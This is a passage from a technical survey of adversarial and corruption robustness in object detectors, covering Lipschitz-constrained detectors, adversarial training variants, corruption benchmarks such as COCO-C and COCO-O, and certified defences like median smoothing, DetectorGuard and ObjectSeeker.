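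LipSSD is an SSD made mostly of layers of the second kind. A convolution stretches some patterns in its input more than others, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest of these stretch factors. Capping that factor at 1 would be enough for the inequality, but the smaller factors would then shrink the signal at every layer and make the network hard to train. Lébé and colleagues therefore push all the factors towards 1. After scaling the matrix of weights $M$, they repeat the update

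$$M \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2}M - \tfrac{1}{2}MM^{\top}M$$

which takes a factor of 0.8 to 0.944, then to 0.995. They also replace most of the activation and pooling layers with versions that preserve the size of gradients. The part that predicts box coordinates stays unconstrained, because it is unclear how well such networks can do regression. LipSSD therefore gives no guarantee about the final detections.

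A looser variant, SLipSSD, rescales the output of each convolution, which improves clean accuracy but raises the Lipschitz constant. A temperature parameter in the classification loss offers finer control over the trade-off. The VOC scores below are for an L2 budget of 3, which limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel:

| Detector | Clean | A_cls | A_loc | DAG | TOG vanishing | TOG relabelling |
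|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 7.0 | 19.5 | 40.0 |
| LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 37.4 | 52.0 |

This budget is small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 3 spread evenly over the 270,000 values of an SSD image changes each value by about 1.5 levels out of 255. Changing every value by 8 levels, as the earlier VOC tests allow, would produce a perturbation of length about 16. LipSSD loses 22 points of accuracy on clean images, nearly as much as the original MTD did, and the A_cls attack still lowers its accuracy to 16.6.

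Part of that loss probably comes from starting without a pre-trained backbone, the component that Li and colleagues found most valuable. LipSSD's constraints rule out ordinary pre-trained weights, and Lébé and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may require a Lipschitz backbone trained on ImageNet.

They also combined the two approaches by training SLipSSD with MTD, and tested the result with a larger budget of 5:

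| Detector | Clean | A_cls | A_loc | DAG | TOG vanishing | TOG relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLipSSD alone | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| SSD with MTD | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD with MTD | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

The combination of SLipSSD and adversarial training performed worse under A_cls and A_loc, the attacks used in training, and better under attacks it had not seen. The gain of up to 15 points that the paper highlights was under the relabelling attack, while gains under the other unseen attacks were between 1.6 and 5.2 points. At this budget, SLipSSD without adversarial training offers little protection.

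The MTD-trained SSD scored 46.6 on clean images and 7.5 under A_cls with batch normalisation and the original training procedure. It scored 64.1 and 16.8 when trained without batch normalisation and with a different optimiser. Some of the drop in clean accuracy that MTD seemed to cause in 2019 may therefore be due to these training choices rather than to adversarial training itself.

The constraints worked better on narrower tasks. On KITTI, where the detector only has to find cars, cyclists and pedestrians, LipSSD scored 76.8 on clean images and 65.3 under A_cls with a budget of 1, compared with 79.8 and 22.9 for SSD. On LARD, a set of simulated landing approaches in which the detector looks for runways, clean accuracy hardly changed (94.8 against 95.1), but A_cls still reduced LipSSD to 22.4. A Lipschitz version of FCOS was much more robust, scoring 67.1 under A_cls, although its clean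 score fell from 96.5 to 88.8. The images in both datasets are 1024 × 1024 pixels, so a budget of 1 changes each value by less than a fifth of a level on average.

The attacks were reasonably strong. Lébé and colleagues computed them on the defended detector, with 40 steps for A_cls and A_loc, 50 for TOG and 100 for DAG. They don't give the step size, but they chose the number of steps so that the attack would reach its budget on every model. This suggests that each step was well below the budget, since a full-budget step could reach it immediately. LipSSD also has no discriminator to fool. Nobody has yet tried an attack that targets its particular weaknesses, such as the unconstrained box predictor.

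### Momentum and task balancing

陇 (2026), in *基于动量加速和任务均衡的目标检测对抗训练方法* ("An adversarial training method for object detection based on momentum acceleration and task balancing"), published in the Chinese *Journal of Software*, returned to adversarial training but replaced PGD with a perturbation search based on Nesterov's 1983 accelerated gradient method. Nesterov's method carries over part of the previous step and evaluates the gradient a little ahead of the current point, so it needs fewer steps when successive gradients point in similar directions. 陇 proves that the new search converges as fast as Nesterov's original method. However, Nesterov's result is for convex problems, and a detector's loss is not a convex function of the pixels.

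The second change adjusts the weights of the classification and localisation losses during training, so that neither dominates. The published ablation reports these mAP scores, with the number of search steps used in training:

| Training search | VOC, clean | VOC, A_cls | VOC, A_loc | COCO, clean | COCO, A_cls | COCO, A_loc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 77.2 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 40.6 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
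| PGD with balancing, 10 steps | 76.6 | 48.5 | 51.1 | 40.4 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| Momentum, 10 steps | 77.0 | 42.2 | 55.5 | 40.5 | 13.5 | 20.8 |
| Both, 10 steps | 77.1 | 41.6 | 55.3 | 40.8 | 16.3 | 20.5 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 76.4 | 43.7 | 50.5 | 40.5 | 7.0 | 11.9 |
| Both, 20 steps | 76.9 | 49.8 | 60.5 | 40.4 | 15.3 | 20.2 |

On COCO, ten steps with momentum gave better scores than twenty PGD steps in half the training time (2,189 minutes against 4,378). Combining momentum with balancing gave inconsistent results. On VOC, balancing alone raised the ten-step A_cls score by 9 points, and adding momentum removed most of that gain. On COCO, balancing alone had no effect, and momentum produced nearly all of the improvement.

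The clean scores are harder to believe. In the re-test by Li and colleagues, plain adversarial training reduced SSD's score to 54.8 on clean VOC images and left it at 20.7 under A_cls. The PGD baseline in the *Journal of Software* scores 77.2 and 39.4, close to the results reported for RobustDet before the re-test (75.4 and 41.5). The ablation tables name the attacks but not their step size or number of steps, so they do not rule out the weakness found in RobustDet. The detector's robust scores are best treated as provisional until someone runs the quarter-budget attack on it.

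### RobustDet's old scores in new papers

Researchers still use published scores after a re-test has overturned them. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues at Qualcomm still ranked RobustDet above MTD and CWAT on both clean and attacked images. They relied on the mAP figures in the RobustDet paper and did not cite the re-evaluation. RobustDet comes last under A_cls with the quarter-budget attack.

The team also ran its own test of RobustDet, and the results differed from those of both earlier studies. They built its switchable layers into a Faster R-CNN, trained it on BDD100k and attacked it with 40 PGD steps and a budget of 16. Its mAP under attack was 6.2, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary detector, while its clean mAP fell from 30.2 to 19.8. In this version, the design gave some protection but lowered clean accuracy by about a third, much like ordinary adversarial training. RobustDet had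 looked promising on VOC because it showed almost no such trade-off. The paper does not give the step size, so even the 6.2 may be too high.

Chen and colleagues used RobustDet as a baseline for their own defence, which raises an alarm when an object detector and a segmentation model disagree about an image. They report a detection rate of 99.9% for their alarm and 19% for RobustDet. The 19% is the share of attacked images on which RobustDet's boxes still matched the true labels closely enough. This is a much harder task than noticing an attack, because RobustDet must still locate the objects in the image, which the alarm does not do.

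## Tests on corrupted and naturally shifted images

Detectors also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Fog, camera shake or heavy file compression can make a detector miss an object that a person still sees easily. Researchers measure resistance to such damage by running models on damaged images and averaging the results. *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (2023) defines this corruption robustness, for a classifier, as

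$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

Here $c$ is a type of corruption, drawn from a set $C$ in proportion to how often it occurs in the real world. The probability is the chance that the model $f$ still gives the right answer $y$ for the corrupted image. The corruption doesn't depend on the model, whereas an attacker searches for the perturbation within the budget that most harms one particular model.

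Worst-case perturbations can affect a model far more than random noise of the same size. In the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain FGSM, the effects of an attacker's changes add up across all $n$ inputs. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical shift in the output is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. An SSD input image has 270,000 values, so in this model the attacker's perturbation shifts the output about 520 times as much as random noise does. Detectors aren't linear, but they show the same pattern. When Xie and colleagues shuffled their DAG perturbations, the detectors lost less than half a point of mAP.

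### Corrupted copies of VOC, COCO and Cityscapes

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, turned three existing test sets into tests of corruption robustness. They used the VOC 2007 test set, the COCO 2017 validation set and the validation set of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Their software damages every image in 15 ways:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
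- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed these corruptions for ImageNet classifiers, and Michaelis and colleagues adapted them to images of any size. Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, so the corrupted datasets (PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C) contain 75 versions of every image. For VOC, that makes 371,400 images.

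Developers are not supposed to train on any of the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a detector handles corruptions that were not in its training data. In earlier experiments, training a network on one distortion did little to improve its performance on others. Michaelis and colleagues supply four more corruptions, including speckle noise and spatter, for tuning.

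### mPC and rPC

The main score is mean performance under corruption (mPC). If $P_{c,s}$ is the detector's score under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then

$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s}, \qquad \text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

The second score, relative performance under corruption (rPC), is the share of its clean score that the detector keeps. $P$ is AP50 on VOC and COCO AP on the other two datasets. These are some of the published results:

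| Dataset | Detector | Backbone | Clean | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6% |
| COCO | Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 49.7% |
| COCO | Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101 | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7% |
| Cityscapes | Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

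The losses in accuracy are large, though much smaller than under a white-box attack, which reduces the accuracy of most undefended detectors to nearly zero. Cityscapes has many small objects, which may explain why the detector lost the most accuracy there.

A better backbone helped more than a better detection head. Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNeXt-101 in Faster R-CNN added 5.0 points on clean COCO images and 5.2 on corrupted ones. Cascade R-CNN, which keeps the ResNet-50 but has a more elaborate head, gained 4.1 points on clean images and only 1.9 on corrupted ones. Michaelis and colleagues reason that the head cannot recover information that the backbone has lost. In later re-tests, Li and colleagues found evidence that the backbone also matters for robustness to adversarial attacks.

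### Training on restyled photographs

Michaelis and colleagues also tried to reduce the losses. They used style-transfer software to repaint each training photograph with the texture of a randomly chosen painting, while keeping the objects and their boxes in place. A detector trained on such images has to rely less on texture. They trained the same Faster R-CNN on ordinary images, on restyled images, and on both together:

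| Training images | VOC clean | VOC mPC | VOC rPC | COCO clean | COCO mPC | COCO rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Restyled | 68.0 | 50.0 | 73.5% | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% |
| Both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 69.9% | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% |

In the first two COCO rows, mPC and rPC rank the detectors differently. The detector trained on ordinary images has the higher mPC (18.2 against 14.1), but the one trained on restyled images has the higher rPC (14.1/21.5, or 66%, against 18.2/36.3, or 50%). The detector trained on restyled images keeps a larger share of its clean score, but it scores lower on both clean and corrupted images. Even a detector that scored 2 on every set of images would have an rPC of 100%. Michaelis and colleagues therefore rank detectors by mPC and use rPC to check whether a gain under corruption goes beyond the gain on clean images.

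Training on both kinds of image gave the highest mPC on all three datasets. It raised mPC by 7.6 points on VOC, 2.2 on COCO and 5.0 on Cityscapes, where mPC went from 12.2 to 17.2. Clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points on VOC and Cityscapes and by 1.7 on COCO.

### Real weather and simulated weather

A detector's performance on simulated snow may not predict its performance on real snow. To test this, Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather photographs from BDD100k. It scored 27.8 on clear test images, 27.6 on rainy ones and 23.6 on snowy ones. The rain test was easy because many of the "rainy" photographs show only wet roads. A detector trained on daytime images scored 30.0 on daytime test images and 21.5 on nighttime ones. Adding restyled images to the training set raised the scores for rain, snow and night by 0.4 to 1.0 points.

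The gain was much larger on Foggy Cityscapes, where the fog is artificial but designed to look real. In the thickest fog, the ordinary detector's score fell from 36.4 to 18.7, while the score of the one trained on both kinds of image fell from 36.3 to 26.2.

Michaelis and colleagues conclude that scores on their benchmark predict performance under natural distortions. The evidence is thin because it comes from three ways of training one detector, and the results on night images don't fit the conclusion. The detector trained only on restyled images had a higher rPC than the ordinary detector on all three corrupted datasets, but it kept slightly less of its daytime score at night (70.0% versus 71.7%).

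They also found that the size of the pixel change poorly predicts how much a corruption harms detection. Fog and brightness alter the whole image but leave local detail intact, while impulse noise changes only a few pixels and is very harmful. On PASCAL-C, the detector did somewhat better under corruptions with a larger average pixel change. A perturbation budget is therefore a poor measure of how harmful a natural change is. Brightening a photograph by 20 levels exceeds a budget of 8 levels, but it would probably do far less harm than an attack within the budget.

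### COCO-O

Adding noise or snow to a photograph doesn't change an object's shape, pose or material. Mao, Chen and colleagues, in *COCO-O*, wanted a test that includes such changes, so they searched the internet for phrases such as "cartoon + dog + car" and labelled the results with COCO's 80 categories. They collected 6,782 images in six domains, which they arranged from most to least visual detail. The last column gives the COCO AP of a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone:

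| Domain | Images | Objects | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 961 | 4,509 | 25.1 |
| Painting | 954 | 4,879 | 23.3 |
| Handmade objects, such as toys and origami | 961 | 3,266 | 16.3 |
| Cartoon | 1,996 | 8,774 | 13.9 |
| Tattoo | 918 | 1,489 | 10.1 |
| Sketch | 992 | 3,707 | 9.8 |

The COCO-O score is the mean over the six domains. For this detector it is 16.4, compared with 37.4 on COCO.

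Detectors that do better on COCO tend to do better on COCO-O as well. To remove this effect, Mao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of 11 classic detectors and defined effective robustness (ER) as the distance above the line:

$$\text{ER} = \text{AP}_{\text{COCO-O}} - 0.45 \times \text{AP}_{\text{COCO}}$$

The Faster R-CNN has an ER of 16.4 − 0.45 × 37.4, or about −0.4. A detector's ER is positive exactly when it keeps more than 45% of its COCO score.

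Mao and colleagues tested more than 100 detectors and found that many improvements on COCO added little or no effective robustness (ER). Adding NAS-FPN, an automatically designed module for combining feature maps, raised Faster R-CNN's COCO score by 0.6 but lowered its COCO-O score by 1.3. DETR scored 42.0 on COCO but only 17.1 on COCO-O, for an ER of −1.8. Longer training raised COCO scores but showed no trend in ER, which suggests some overfitting to COCO. The backbone again mattered most. With the transformer backbone PVTv2-B2, Faster R-CNN gained 8.2 points on COCO and 8.5 on COCO-O, and its ER rose to 4.3.

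Among the strongest detectors of the time, those with similar COCO scores could differ widely on COCO-O. The supplement to *COCO-O* (2023) lists GRiT at 60.4 on COCO and 42.9 on COCO-O, while ViT-Adapter scored 58.8 and 34.3. YOLOv6-L6 ranked ninth on COCO and eighteenth on COCO-O. EVA, a very large pre-trained model, ranked first on both, with 64.2 and 57.8. Its ER was 28.9, while no detector trained only on COCO and the standard ImageNet set had an ER above 7.9.

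Mao and colleagues credit the extra training data for the large models' results, but they warn that this training may have included cartoons and drawings. If so, COCO-O does not test these models on kinds of images absent from their training, whereas it does for a detector trained only on photographs.

### Results since 2025

Large pre-trained models have now almost closed the gap between COCO and COCO-O scores. In *DINOv3* (2025), a detector built on a frozen 7-billion-parameter backbone scored 65.6 on COCO and 66.4 on COCO-O. The model in *SAM 3* (2025), which finds every object matching a short phrase, scored 56.4 on COCO and 55.7 on COCO-O without training on COCO. Another detector in the same comparison, LLMDet-L, scored almost as high on COCO (55.6) but only 49.8 on COCO-O.

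COCO-O has about four labelled objects per image and COCO about seven, so COCO has more crowded scenes. A higher score on COCO-O than on COCO therefore doesn't mean that sketches are easier to recognise than photographs. Mao and colleagues found that the larger share of single-object images in COCO-O made a negligible difference, but their finding predates any detector that did equally well on both datasets.

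Strong noise is still a problem. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) tested a vision-language detector, which accepts class names as text, on COCO-C. The detector's mAP approached zero at high severity under all three kinds of noise and under pixelation. *Differences in Detection* (2026) examined a Mask R-CNN whose backbone had been developed for robustness. Gaussian noise of medium severity still affected it strongly, but also made it find a few objects it had missed in the clean images.

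Newer papers don't always use the corrupted datasets in the original way. *FACTOR* (2026) tests on PASCAL-C only at the highest of the five severities, so its scores can't be compared with an mPC over all five. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) lists a different dataset that is also called COCO-C, based on damage to real cameras. Some researchers combine several tests, as in *GramLoop* (2026), which runs DINOv3 on COCO-C, COCO-O and COCO-P, the last of which has 17 perturbations inspired by real conditions.

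### Adversarial examples as extra training data

Adversarial examples can also help a detector cope with ordinary damage. For each training image, Det-AdvProp, the method in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, does the following:

1. It makes one adversarial version from the classification loss and one from the localisation loss, each with a single FGSM step and a budget of usually 1.
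2. It keeps the version with the higher total loss, as MTD does.
3. It computes the loss on the clean image and on the adversarial one, and updates the detector to lower the sum.

The clean and adversarial images pass through separate batch normalisation layers. Suppose a feature averages 2 on clean images and 4 on adversarial ones. A shared layer might subtract about 3, which is wrong for both, while separate layers subtract 2 and 4. After training, the developer discards the layers for adversarial images, so the finished detector runs as fast as an ordinary one.

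The detectors were EfficientDets of several sizes, trained on COCO. To test domain shift, the team ran them on VOC 2012 without retraining. AA stands for AutoAugment, and all scores use the COCO metric:

| Detector | COCO, ordinary | COCO, Det-AdvProp | COCO-C, ordinary | COCO-C, Det-AdvProp | COCO-C, with AA | VOC, ordinary | VOC, Det-AdvProp | VOC, with AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
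| D0 | 34.3 | 34.7 | 21.4 | 22.2 | 22.7 | 55.6 | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| D3 | 46.8 | 47.6 | 28.8 | 30.8 | 32.0 | 65.7 | 66.2 | 66.4 |
| D4 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 30.1 | 32.8 | 33.9 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| D5 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 35.0 | 67.4 | 68.2 | 68.7 |

The paper's abstract claims gains of 1.1 points on clean COCO, 3.8 under natural distortions and 1.3 under domain shift. These are the largest gains for any detector size, and all three come from combining Det-AdvProp with AutoAugment. Det-AdvProp alone added at most 0.8, 2.7 and 0.8 points, respectively.

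The gains on clean images may also be slightly overstated. For each detector size, the team chose between targeted attacks, which push the detector towards random false labels, and untargeted ones. It picked whichever gave the better clean score, apparently on the same validation images used for the reported results. With untargeted attacks, the three smallest detectors scored 0.1 to 0.3 points lower on clean images than with ordinary training. The COCO-C gains are more reliable, since every size improved with both kinds of attack.

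### Why clean accuracy can rise

Adversarial training to defend a detector usually lowers its accuracy on clean images, and MTD reduced SSD's clean mAP on VOC by a third. Det-AdvProp differs from MTD in three ways: it uses a perturbation budget of 1 instead of 8, also trains on the clean version of every image, and has separate normalisation layers for clean images.

The small budget can't be the whole explanation. When the same team gave EfficientDet-D3 MTD-style training with a budget of 1, its clean score still fell from 46.8 to 45.3, whereas Det-AdvProp raised it to 47.6. The clean images, the separate layers or both must matter, but the comparison changes both at once, so it can't show which. Extra computation explains little of the gain. Det-AdvProp takes about three times as long as ordinary training, but tripling the length of ordinary training raised D3's clean score only to 47.0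 and didn't change its COCO-C score.

These changes explain why the clean score can rise. The adversarial images are harder versions of the training images, recomputed against the current detector, and they discourage it from relying on fragile details. Earlier research had found that such images help networks learn shapes. Too large a budget hurts small detectors, whose clean scores fell when it rose from 1 to 3.

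The extra images have to be added during detection training to help much. The team also tried backbones that others had made more robust as ImageNet classifiers, including one trained with adversarial examples, but the advantage largely disappeared once the backbones were used in detectors. Michaelis and colleagues had similarly found that restyling only the ImageNet images used for pre-training raised mPC on COCO by less than a point. Both results fit the finding of Awais and colleagues that ordinary detection training can erase a backbone's robustness.

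### Average scores and attacks

Det-AdvProp's gains on COCO-C were largest under random noise, at 4.4 points for Gaussian noise and 4.1 for shot noise. This makes sense because the adversarial perturbations used in training are also small changes spread over all the pixels. But the team tested only on corrupted and shifted images, so the 3.8-point gain is not evidence that Det-AdvProp protects against PGD.

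If random noise that changes pixel values by at most 8 levels breaks a detector, an attacker with a budget of 8 can do at least as much damage, because the attacker can add the same noise. If the detector withstands the noise, the attacker may still find a harmful perturbation that the test didn't include. Neither conclusion follows from results on fog or snow, which change pixels by far more than 8 levels.

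The average can also hide a complete failure under one corruption. A detector that scores 20 under each of 14 corruptions and 0 under snow has an mPC of 18.7, slightly higher than that of the Faster R-CNN that Michaelis and colleagues tested on COCO. Anyone planning to use such a detector in winter needs its separate score for snow.

Corruption tests have one advantage over adversarial attacks, since the damage to the image is fixed in advance. RobustDet looked strong because the first attacks on it searched poorly for harmful perturbations. A corruption test involves no search, so it can't overstate robustness in this way.

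RobustDet scored 13.7 on COCO-O, compared with 18.7 for an ordinary SSD. Mao and colleagues concluded that adversarially robust detectors generalise poorly, but both detectors kept about 44% of their clean scores (31.0 for RobustDet and 42.0 for SSD). RobustDet's lower score on COCO-O therefore reflects its lower accuracy in general, not a particular weakness on unusual images. RobustDet also failed against the later attacks with smaller steps, so its results can't show how a detector that does resist attacks would perform on sketches and tattoos.

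## Detectors with mathematical guarantees

A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a better one, as RobustDet did. A certificate removes this uncertainty because it is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a detector's output beyond a stated bound, even if the attacker knows the whole system. A detector's worst-case accuracy is at least its certified score and at most its accuracy under PGD.

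The most direct way to prove robustness is to work out which outputs a network can produce when its input varies within a given range. This is very hard for large networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a detection task for software that attempts such proofs. The detector is a YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone. Its input images are 52 × 52 pixels, which amounts to 8,112 numbers, compared with 270,000 for SSD. The software must prove that, for every perturbation within the limit, at least one of the 845 boxes still detects the object with enough confidence.

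Lébé and colleagues, who developed LipSSD, wrote in 2026 that formal verification does not yet work for large detectors and datasets. Certificates for full-size detectors rely on simpler operations, such as adding noise to the image or covering parts of it.

### Median smoothing

Randomised smoothing began as a defence for image classifiers. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certification, gives the radius within which no attack can change the winner:

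$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the vote shares of the two leading classes (with a margin for sampling error), and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The radius limits the overall (L2) length of the perturbation. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.32.

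Box coordinates are numbers, so voting doesn't suit them. Averaging them works poorly too, because a few extreme predictions can shift the mean a long way. Suppose the left edge of a box can lie anywhere from 0 to 400 pixels and its mean over the noisy copies is 200. For an attack of length $\sigma/2$, the proof guarantees only that the mean stays between 123 and 277, even if the predicted edge is at 200 for nearly all the copies.

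Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use the median instead. Let $h_p(x)$ be the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy outputs for image $x$ lies. For any attack $\delta$ shorter than $\epsilon$,

$$h_{\underline{p}}(x) \le h_p(x+\delta) \le h_{\overline{p}}(x), \qquad \underline{p} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\tfrac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right), \quad \overline{p} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\tfrac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

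For the median, $p = 0.5$ and $\Phi^{-1}(p) = 0$, so the two limits are $\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$. If the attack radius $\epsilon$ is half the noise level $\sigma$, these are $\Phi(-0.5) = 0.31$ and $\Phi(0.5) = 0.69$. The median under attack lies between about the 31st and 69th percentiles of the outputs on the clean image with noise added.

To see why, suppose the left edge of a dog's box is at pixel 104 or lower in 69% of the noisy copies. The attack shifts all the copies by half a standard deviation of the noise, which at worst lowers that share to 50%. The edge is still at 104 or lower in half of the attacked copies, so the median can't exceed 104. If the 31st percentile is 97, the median can't fall below 97, by the same reasoning.

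The defender can only estimate these percentiles, so Chiang and colleagues run the detector on 2,000 noisy copies of each image and choose slightly wider limits, so that each limit holds with 99.999% confidence. In the example, the upper limit would be roughly the 1,470th of the 2,000 sorted values instead of the 1,383rd.

### Lining up the boxes

The median makes sense only if the 2,000 values describe the same object. Detectors return lists of varying length in no fixed order, so the first box may be a dog in one noisy copy and a car in the next. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by the vertical and then the horizontal position of their centres. They also group the boxes into bins by class and by which cell of a 3 × 3 grid contains the centre, so that if the detector misses the dog in some copies, the boxes in other bins keep their places. They fill empty places with the value infinity.

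The program treats the class label as a fifth coordinate and certifies it only if its upper and lower limits are the same. For the box, it tries all 16 combinations of the limits on the four edges and takes the lowest IoU with the true box. Suppose the median box matches a true box 100 pixels square, and each edge can move by up to 10 pixels. The worst case is a box 80 pixels square, with an IoU of 0.64, which is above the threshold of 0.5. If each edge can move by up to 15 pixels, the lowest IoU is 0.49, and the certificate fails.

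### Certified accuracy on COCO

Chiang and colleagues tested three ready-made detectors on 5,000 COCO images, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and an attack radius of 0.36. At this ratio, the limits on the median are about the 7th and 93rd percentiles. The scores are AP50:

| Detector | Without smoothing | Smoothed, clean images | Smoothed, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 4.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3 | 30.5 | 1.7 |
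| Faster R-CNN | 50.5 | 29.9 | 1.5 |

Smoothing lowered YOLOv3's score on clean images by a third, even though a denoising network first cleaned up each noisy copy. Without the denoiser, the smoothed detector scored only 9.5 on clean images and 0.4 certified. Binning the boxes also mattered, since the scores were 17.6 clean and 1.2 certified when boxes were sorted by objectness without bins.

The certified score is low partly because it accounts for false boxes that an attack could add. Certified precision is the number of guaranteed correct boxes divided by the largest number of boxes that any permitted attack could produce. On 500 images, at an objectness threshold of 0.8, recall fell from 16.1% on clean images to 9.1% certified, while precision fell from 89.3% to 28.9%. With a radius of 0.10, certified recall was 13.5% and certified precision was 63.1%.

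An actual attack, twenty steps of DAG against the smoothed detector, did much less damage, lowering recall by only 1.1%. Chiang and colleagues conclude that their bound is probably quite loose. They may be right, but the attack estimated each gradient from just five noisy copies, so a better attack might do more harm, and the test does little to narrow the gap between 4.2 and 32.0.

Even the certified 4.2 holds only for tiny perturbations, within a radius of 0.36. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value of one pixel by 92 levels out of 255 uses up that radius. If the change is spread evenly over an SSD image, each value can change by less than a fifth of a level, far below the usual limit of 8 levels.

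### DetectorGuard

A patch attack exceeds this limit, since turning a single pixel from black to white is already a change of length 1.7. Patch certificates instead let the attacker choose any pixel values within a small area.

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs a second network beside an ordinary detector and cross-checks their outputs. The second network marks where the image contains objects, whatever their class. Each of its features depends on only 33 × 33 pixels, and neighbouring features are 8 pixels apart. A patch 32 pixels wide can therefore affect at most (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8 features in each direction, or 64 of the 2,304 in the feature map.

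The network adds up class scores over small windows and replaces negative scores with zero, so an attacker trying to hide an object can at best reduce the affected scores to zero. The proof procedure sets those scores to zero for each permitted patch position and checks whether the remaining scores still mark the object.

If the second network marks a cluster of points that no box from the detector covers, DetectorGuard raises an alert. If only the detector finds an object, DetectorGuard accepts the detection, because the second network misses many objects.

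DetectorGuard guarantees that it will either detect part of a certified object or raise an alert, whichever of the permitted positions the attacker chooses for the patch. The guarantee doesn't cover the class label or prevent an attacker from deliberately triggering alerts.

Xiang and Mittal measured certified recall, the share of true objects with this guarantee, for a patch of 32 × 32 pixels in images resized to 416 × 416. With YOLOv4 as the detector, certified recall on VOC was 24.6% when the patch was far from the object, 18.6% when it was close and 7.5% when it was on the object. On COCO, the rates were 10.1%, 6.5% and 1.9%. AP on clean images fell by at most half a point, but 4.0% of clean VOC images and 1.6% of clean COCO images set off false alerts.

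Even a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean images raised the VOC rates only to 28.6%, 20.7% and 8.3%, so the second network must be the main limit. Object size also affects the rates. More than 44% of COCO objects are smaller than the patch, while the rate for dogs, which tend to be large in VOC photographs, reached about 60% for close patches.

### ObjectSeeker

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, dropped the second network and relied on the ordinary detector alone:

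1. Draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, evenly spaced. Each line divides the image into two parts. Cover each part in turn, which gives 120 partly covered images.
2. Run the detector on all of these and on the original image.
3. Discard a box from a covered image if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the original image.
4. Merge similar boxes among those left, and add them to the boxes from the original image.

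If a patch is to the left of a dog, a vertical line can probably separate them. Covering everything to the left of that line removes the patch, so the attacker can't influence what the detector finds in the rest of the image. The defender doesn't need to know the patch's size, shape or position.

An attacker could still try to exploit the third step by creating a false box in the original image, so that ObjectSeeker discards the good one. Suppose the dog's true box has an area of 10,000 pixels, and the detector finds a box of 5,000 pixels inside it on a covered image. A false box can remove this one only by covering more than 60% of it, or 3,000 pixels. The false box then covers at least 30% of the dog and has the right label, so it counts as a detection itself. In general, if $b_m$ is the box from the covered image and $b_{gt}$ the true box, the final output is certain to cover more than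 a share $T$ of the object when

$$\frac{0.6\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b_{gt}|}{|b_{gt}|} > T$$

where the bars denote area and $b_m \setminus b_{gt}$ is the part of the found box outside the true one. An object receives a certificate if this holds for every permitted patch position, each time with some covered image from which the patch is completely gone.

Xiang and colleagues compared the two defences using the same detector, YOLOR, and a square patch covering 1% of the image. The table gives certified recall in per cent:

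| Dataset | Defence | Label guaranteed | Far | Close | On the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | DetectorGuard | no | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | no | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | yes | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
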